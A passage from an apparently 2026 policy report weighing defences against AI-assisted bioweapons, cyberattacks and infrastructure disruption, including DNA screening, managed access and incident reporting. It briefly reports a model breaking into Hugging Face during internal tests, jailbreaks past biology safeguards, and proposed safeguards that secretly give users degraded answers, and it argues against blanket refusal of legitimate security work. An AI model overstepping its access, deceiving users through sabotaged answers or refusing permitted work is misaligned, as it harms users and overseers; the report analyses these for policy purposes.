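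Suppliers may be a weaker point than the screening software. Khan and Thorat describe an earlier test in which a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, ordered disguised sequences from a toxin and a pandemic virus, with the FBI's knowledge. Most suppliers shipped them, including members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening body. The consortium said its system had worked as intended. Even so, a tool that recognises 97 per cent of dangerous sequences gives no protection if the supplier doesn't run it or ships flagged orders anyway.

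### Who has to screen

In the United States, screening was voluntary for years, and a 2024 framework then tied it loosely to federal research money. A stricter policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will check the screening software and test suppliers with realistic attempts to fool them, which is the right response to Esvelt's result. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

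The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science). The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back these older machines.

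A bigger gap is that the policy covers the people least likely to attack anyone. It requires scientists with federal grants to use a certified supplier, but places no such requirement on a lone attacker using private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy will protect the public mainly if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers, as Esvelt hopes. NTI notes that suppliers are not required to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

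Two bills in Congress would help to close the gap. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry has to run, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. The manufacturers would bear the cost of screening, but they would also gain from a universal rule because it would stop careless competitors from undercutting them.

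Britain and the EU are further behind:

- **United Kingdom:** DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the science department expects of suppliers and buyers, but it is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law.
- **European Union:** The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for every company that sells synthetic DNA there, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect its adoption in 2027. Health ministers held their first debate on it only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

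China has no national screening rule, though some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American law could reach many foreign suppliers anyway. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, and suppliers that want their business would have to comply. They think rules covering the whole American market could make about half of all orders worldwide less risky.

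Screening by only some bioscience suppliers offers much less protection if attackers know which ones do not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also include keeping public information vague enough that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

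Screening DNA orders seems cheap for what it may prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefits at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software has cut the cost. That estimate depends on the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody knows well. Screening cannot stop someone who takes a pathogen from a laboratory or from nature, and Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

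### Verified scientists and dangerous data

Managed access applies customer checks to AI models. SecureBio wants it to be the default for advanced biological abilities, under one national standard. Each developer now decides for itself who gets access, so a user rejected by one can try another, as the reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case did.

AI developers could copy the two-step check that DNA suppliers use. They would verify the identity of anyone who wants advanced help with biology, but ask about purpose only for the few requests that could contribute to a catastrophe. Most biologists would then not have to explain their purpose. A researcher without an institution would still struggle to prove a legitimate purpose, and an appeals process would help only if it were quick.

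The evidence for managed access is mostly indirect. Nobody has published a measurement of how many dangerous users identity checks turn away. These checks should work better against novices and outsiders than against insiders. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and if that is right, he would have passed any check on credentials.

Some alternatives are worse. The Frontier Model Forum's list of experimental safeguards includes training a model on false information about weapons and secretly giving slow or useless answers to users who seem suspicious. The Forum warns that both could mislead legitimate scientists. A vaccine researcher may waste months on a subtly wrong answer, whereas after a refusal they can look elsewhere.

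Specialised biological models need a different approach because they learn from laboratory data rather than text, and many are open. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling the most dangerous new data before any developer can train on it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

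| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, change hosts and escape detection |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
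| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural strains |

Level 0 data would stay open, and the controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments. An approved scientist submits code, which runs on the data inside a closed system, and only checked results leave. If the scientist trains a model on the most hazardous data, its weights stay inside too. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records in a similar way, though nobody has used such a system to train a large AI model.

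Some evidence suggests that data matters this much. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein design model, made it noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and a similar omission did the same to Evo 2. But the levels are based on the assumption that a model needs experimental results, such as measurements of how a mutation affects a virus, to learn the most dangerous things. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If later models do this well, controls on experimental data will achieve much less.

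The proposal covers new data because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would suspend controls on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. The restrictions would hinder open science, so the upper levels of control need to stay narrow. But the controls could make open biological models safer to publish, since a user who wanted to restore a missing ability would have trouble finding the data to do so.

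### When prevention fails

Prevention deserves more weight in biology than in computing because an epidemic grows without further help from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection brings 1,024 new cases for every original one. A measure that prevents 30 per cent of infections in each round cuts this to about 29, and one that prevents half cuts it to one.

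The same arithmetic strongly supports defences that work only partly. Air filters and better ventilation remove germs from a room before anybody has identified them. Engineers can measure how many germs this equipment removes, but there is much less evidence on how many infections it prevents in ordinary schools and offices. Installing it across a country is also expensive, and most of the benefit would come from fewer routine colds and cases of flu.

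Early detection gives health services more time to respond. If infections double every four days, a service that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner faces an eighth as many cases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a national system that tests wastewater and reads all the genetic material in a sample, so that it can pick up pathogens nobody was looking for. It also recommends a dedicated fund that pays for the system over several years and releases emergency money automatically. Multi-year funding matters because governments tend to neglect such systems between pandemics, and a laboratory that has laid off its staff cannot restart in a week.

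The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extremely fast for a vaccine, but too late for the first waves. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. This is a major advantage over restrictions on AI, which bring no benefit if nobody attempts the feared attack.

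Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also hope that good defences will deter attackers by making success less likely. That might deter a government that wants a military advantage, but it is less likely to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and would settle for a smaller epidemic.

Malicious software can also spread by itself. In 2017 the WannaCry program disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. But Microsoft had released the fix two months earlier, and technicians could disconnect and wipe infected machines, an option doctors don't have with infected patients.

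### Defending computer networks

A programmer who asks a model to find the weakness in a login page may own the page or may plan to rob its users. The request, the skill involved and the correct answer are the same either way. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which the model usually cannot determine.

Blanket refusal suits hacking poorly because finding and understanding software flaws is part of everyday programming. A model that refused to help with this would leave many programmers with less secure software, while criminals could switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. In biology, few people need help with the most dangerous steps, so a developer can refuse that help and inconvenience a fairly small profession.

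Developers can make it easier to check whether a user has permission to attack a system. Before a model attacks a website, for example, the developer could require the user to place a code on the site, as owners already do to obtain some security certificates. This would not work for software that anyone can download and inspect, so the developer might let any user have the model find and repair flaws in it but reserve finished attack programs for verified professionals. Refusal still makes sense for work with hardly any legitimate use, such as writing ransomware to attack a named hospital.

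An account's behaviour over time often reveals more than any single request. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the clearest sign of a dangerous user was moving through a network after breaking in. Monitoring for such behaviour interferes little with ordinary programmers, although it requires the company to read or scan their work. Bans are weak because a banned user can soon return under another account. Information from an investigation may be more useful than the ban, because the company can use it to warn the victims.

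Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that cybersecurity already has organisations through which companies exchange reports of attacks, but nothing comparable links AI companies and government on biological threats. A company that discovers its model can give dangerous weapons advice may now break export control law by describing the problem to others, so staying silent is legally safer. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes a permanent centre where staff with security clearances from companies and government would share classified information, starting with biology, where the gap is largest.

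Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, is a sensible use of the months before rivals catch up. SecureBio calls the project an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A standing arrangement could set in advance which software makers and public bodies get a new model first. But fixing flaws was the slow part of Glasswing, so paying maintainers and updating users' software automatically would probably prevent more break-ins than finding more flaws.

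The best-supported measure is ordinary good security practice. Britain's NCSC thinks that steps such as prompt updates and strong login checks would stop nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen this autumn. That judgement comes from people who investigate real attacks, which makes it better evidence than exists for any restriction on models. It may not hold against models like GPT-6.2 Astra, though even AISI's hardened network had nobody monitoring its alarms, which limits it as evidence.

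Organisations neglect this work because it costs money now and the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen. Part of the loss from an attack also falls on others. Criminals who break into a payroll company, for example, can steal the bank details of employees who had no say in its security. Governments can correct some of this neglect by buying only from suppliers that meet a basic security standard.

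### Keeping essential services running

Operators of power, water and hospital systems control most of the factors that determine whether a break-in causes an outage. They can take controllers off the public internet, separate the office network from the machinery, keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, and practise working by hand.

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 show that some of the remaining work is basic. Putting an exposed controller behind a protected connection removes the easiest way in, whether the attacker has a frontier model or a list of default passwords. Few organisations expect to sustain manual operation beyond two days, and an inexpensive drill would show an operator whether it could do so.

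Legal cybersecurity duties vary a lot between services. Large American electricity companies must follow binding standards, and fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day. American water systems have had much less oversight. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry groups. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. In the EU, operators of essential services must manage cyber risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours.

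The rules may not explain why attackers disrupted water and not the American grid, because power companies are also larger and richer, and attackers had easier targets. There is a case for duties either way, because an operator that leaves a pump exposed puts its customers at risk, and most of them cannot choose another water company.

A duty alone won't help a town whose water system has one technician, and it may hurt if paperwork takes up the technician's time. Small utilities need somebody to do the work with them, such as a regional team that serves 50 towns. If securing a system cost $10,000, an invented figure, securing all 152,000 American public water systems would cost about $1.5 billion, though many would not need it. Separating the networks of a large old plant would cost far more than $10,000, because some of its equipment may need replacing.

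Restricting AI models would only partly reduce the risk to critical infrastructure. It would do little to protect industrial controllers exposed to the internet, or to stop states that have their own hackers. It helps more against activists and criminals who lack industrial knowledge, although they could also use open-weight models to interpret equipment manuals. For hospitals, the most useful restriction may be one that keeps models from helping extortion gangs break into office systems. Even with that restriction, a hospital is much safer if it can run for a week without its computers than if it relies on every AI developer to refuse to help attackers.

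### Measures that serve all three risks

Models should be tested independently before release, so that developers are not the only judges of their own products. SecureBio writes that some companies already let outsiders test their models, but often set the scope of the tests themselves and don't have to act on the results. It suggests requiring independent biological tests for any model that the US government buys or uses. One of its examples, BioTIER, checks whether a model still refuses a dangerous request when the user disguises it, and whether it still answers harmless ones. Without the second check, a model could pass by refusing everything.

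The case for compulsory testing is strongest today for hacking, because tests of hacking ability most closely resemble the harm people fear, although the stakes in biology are higher. Testing also delays release, and a month is a large part of a frontier model's useful life now that some developers release several models a season.

**Incident reporting.** Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Anything that weakens a claim in it would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. If a developer claims that a novice cannot get past the biology safeguards, a jailbreak that a novice could use to get past them would be reportable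 even if nobody has misused it.

Ortega would count near misses as incidents, a practice borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. This is much better than rules that apply only after someone is hurt. The agency could also require every relevant developer to fix a weakness that one of them discovered. But the proposal covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could also write safety cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to require this.

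The case for incident reporting is strongest for hacking, because incidents are frequent and a prompt warning can protect the next victim. The main danger is that trivial reports could overwhelm the agency receiving them. If a developer finds hundreds of minor jailbreaks a week, a shared severity scale would help the agency sort them.

Securing a model's weights is meant to stop thieves from copying them and using the model without refusals, identity checks or bans. The case for it is strongest for cyber misuse, because a thief can use the stolen ability immediately, without a laboratory. Security is most useful while the model is well ahead of open-weight models, and much less useful once anyone can download an equivalent. The burden falls mainly on the developer, whose researchers have to work with less access and more checks. There is little public evidence of how well these defences would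 hold against a determined state, since companies have good reasons to keep the details secret.

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its carelessness helped to cause. It suits hacking and smaller infrastructure attacks best, because the losses are often measurable and a large developer could afford to cover them. But victims seldom know whether an intruder used a model, so it would be hard to prove that one made the difference. Liability is an even weaker deterrent for pandemics, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Damages for ten thousand deaths would already bankrupt a developer, so the risk of ten million deaths would give it no further financial reason to be careful.

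A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it behaves responsibly. SecureBio proposes one for developers that submit to biological testing and fix what the testers find. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would add tax credits and preference in government contracts. Hersman would keep information that companies share with the proposed centre from being used to punish them. These incentives are reasonable because a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid looking for problems. But protection should depend on fixing the problems, because if taking the test were enough, a developer could pay for an easy one and be safer in court than a careful rival.

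The case for a **power to block** models is strongest for biological risk, because no later penalty or software update can undo an epidemic. But biology is also where officials would find it hardest to prove that a model had become too dangerous. Although the evidence is better for hacking, blocking a model there does more unintended harm. The export order of June 2026, for example, took Mythos 5 away from cyber defenders.

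One way to ease this problem is to default to the narrowest effective restriction. An agency that doubted a model's biological safeguards could order the developer to limit advanced biology to verified users while testing continued. Patients, programmers and translators could still use the product. The agency should need much stronger evidence to withdraw the whole model, and a court should be able to review either decision quickly.

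### Open-weight models

Because nobody can recall published weights, publication deserves a separate decision, even if the same model has already passed the tests for closed release.

Evaluators should also test open models differently, by first removing the model's refusals and retraining it on whatever relevant material is available, as an attacker could. Results with the safeguards on are weak evidence of an open model's risk. If the modified model adds nothing important to what existing open models can do, publishing it poses little extra risk to the public and gives users more privacy and independence.

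Biological misuse is the strongest reason to withhold model weights. If a model might give real help with a pandemic pathogen, waiting six months for better evidence only delays its benefits, whereas a mistaken release can't be undone. A permanent ban on publishing models that are good at hacking would be harder to justify, because older software flaws get fixed and defenders need strong models too.

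Removing dangerous biological information from the training data is the most promising safeguard that still works after a model is published, though the evidence so far comes from small models. DNA screening, wastewater testing and secure water pumps will help even after someone abroad publishes a model that others wanted to keep closed.

### Matching measures to risks

In this table, "weak" marks a judgement with little direct evidence behind it.

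| Risk | Main obstacle to attackers | Best-supported measure | What model restriction adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice makes a known pathogen | Laboratory skill and materials | Screening of all DNA orders and customers; good software tests, but weak evidence on real attackers | Keeps detailed advice from unverified users; weak | Delays for biologists, especially those without an institution |
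| Expert or state makes a worse pathogen | Knowing which changes work, and testing them | Early detection and vaccines, with controls on the most dangerous new data; weak | Little against insiders; perhaps more if it covers specialised tools; weak | Standing public budgets and less open science |
| Break-ins to computer networks | Updated software, strong logins and alert staff | Ordinary security practice and faster repair | Some months in which only defenders have the best models | Refusals and slower help for defenders |
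| Disruption of hospitals and small utilities | Often very little | Protected controllers, offline backups and practised manual work | Fewer capable criminals; almost nothing where controllers are exposed; weak | Money and staff that small operators lack |
| Long regional blackout | Many different sites, and engineers who restore power | Separate networks, independent safety systems and binding duties; weak against AI-assisted attacks | Keeps help from novices but hardly affects states; weak | Replacement of old equipment |
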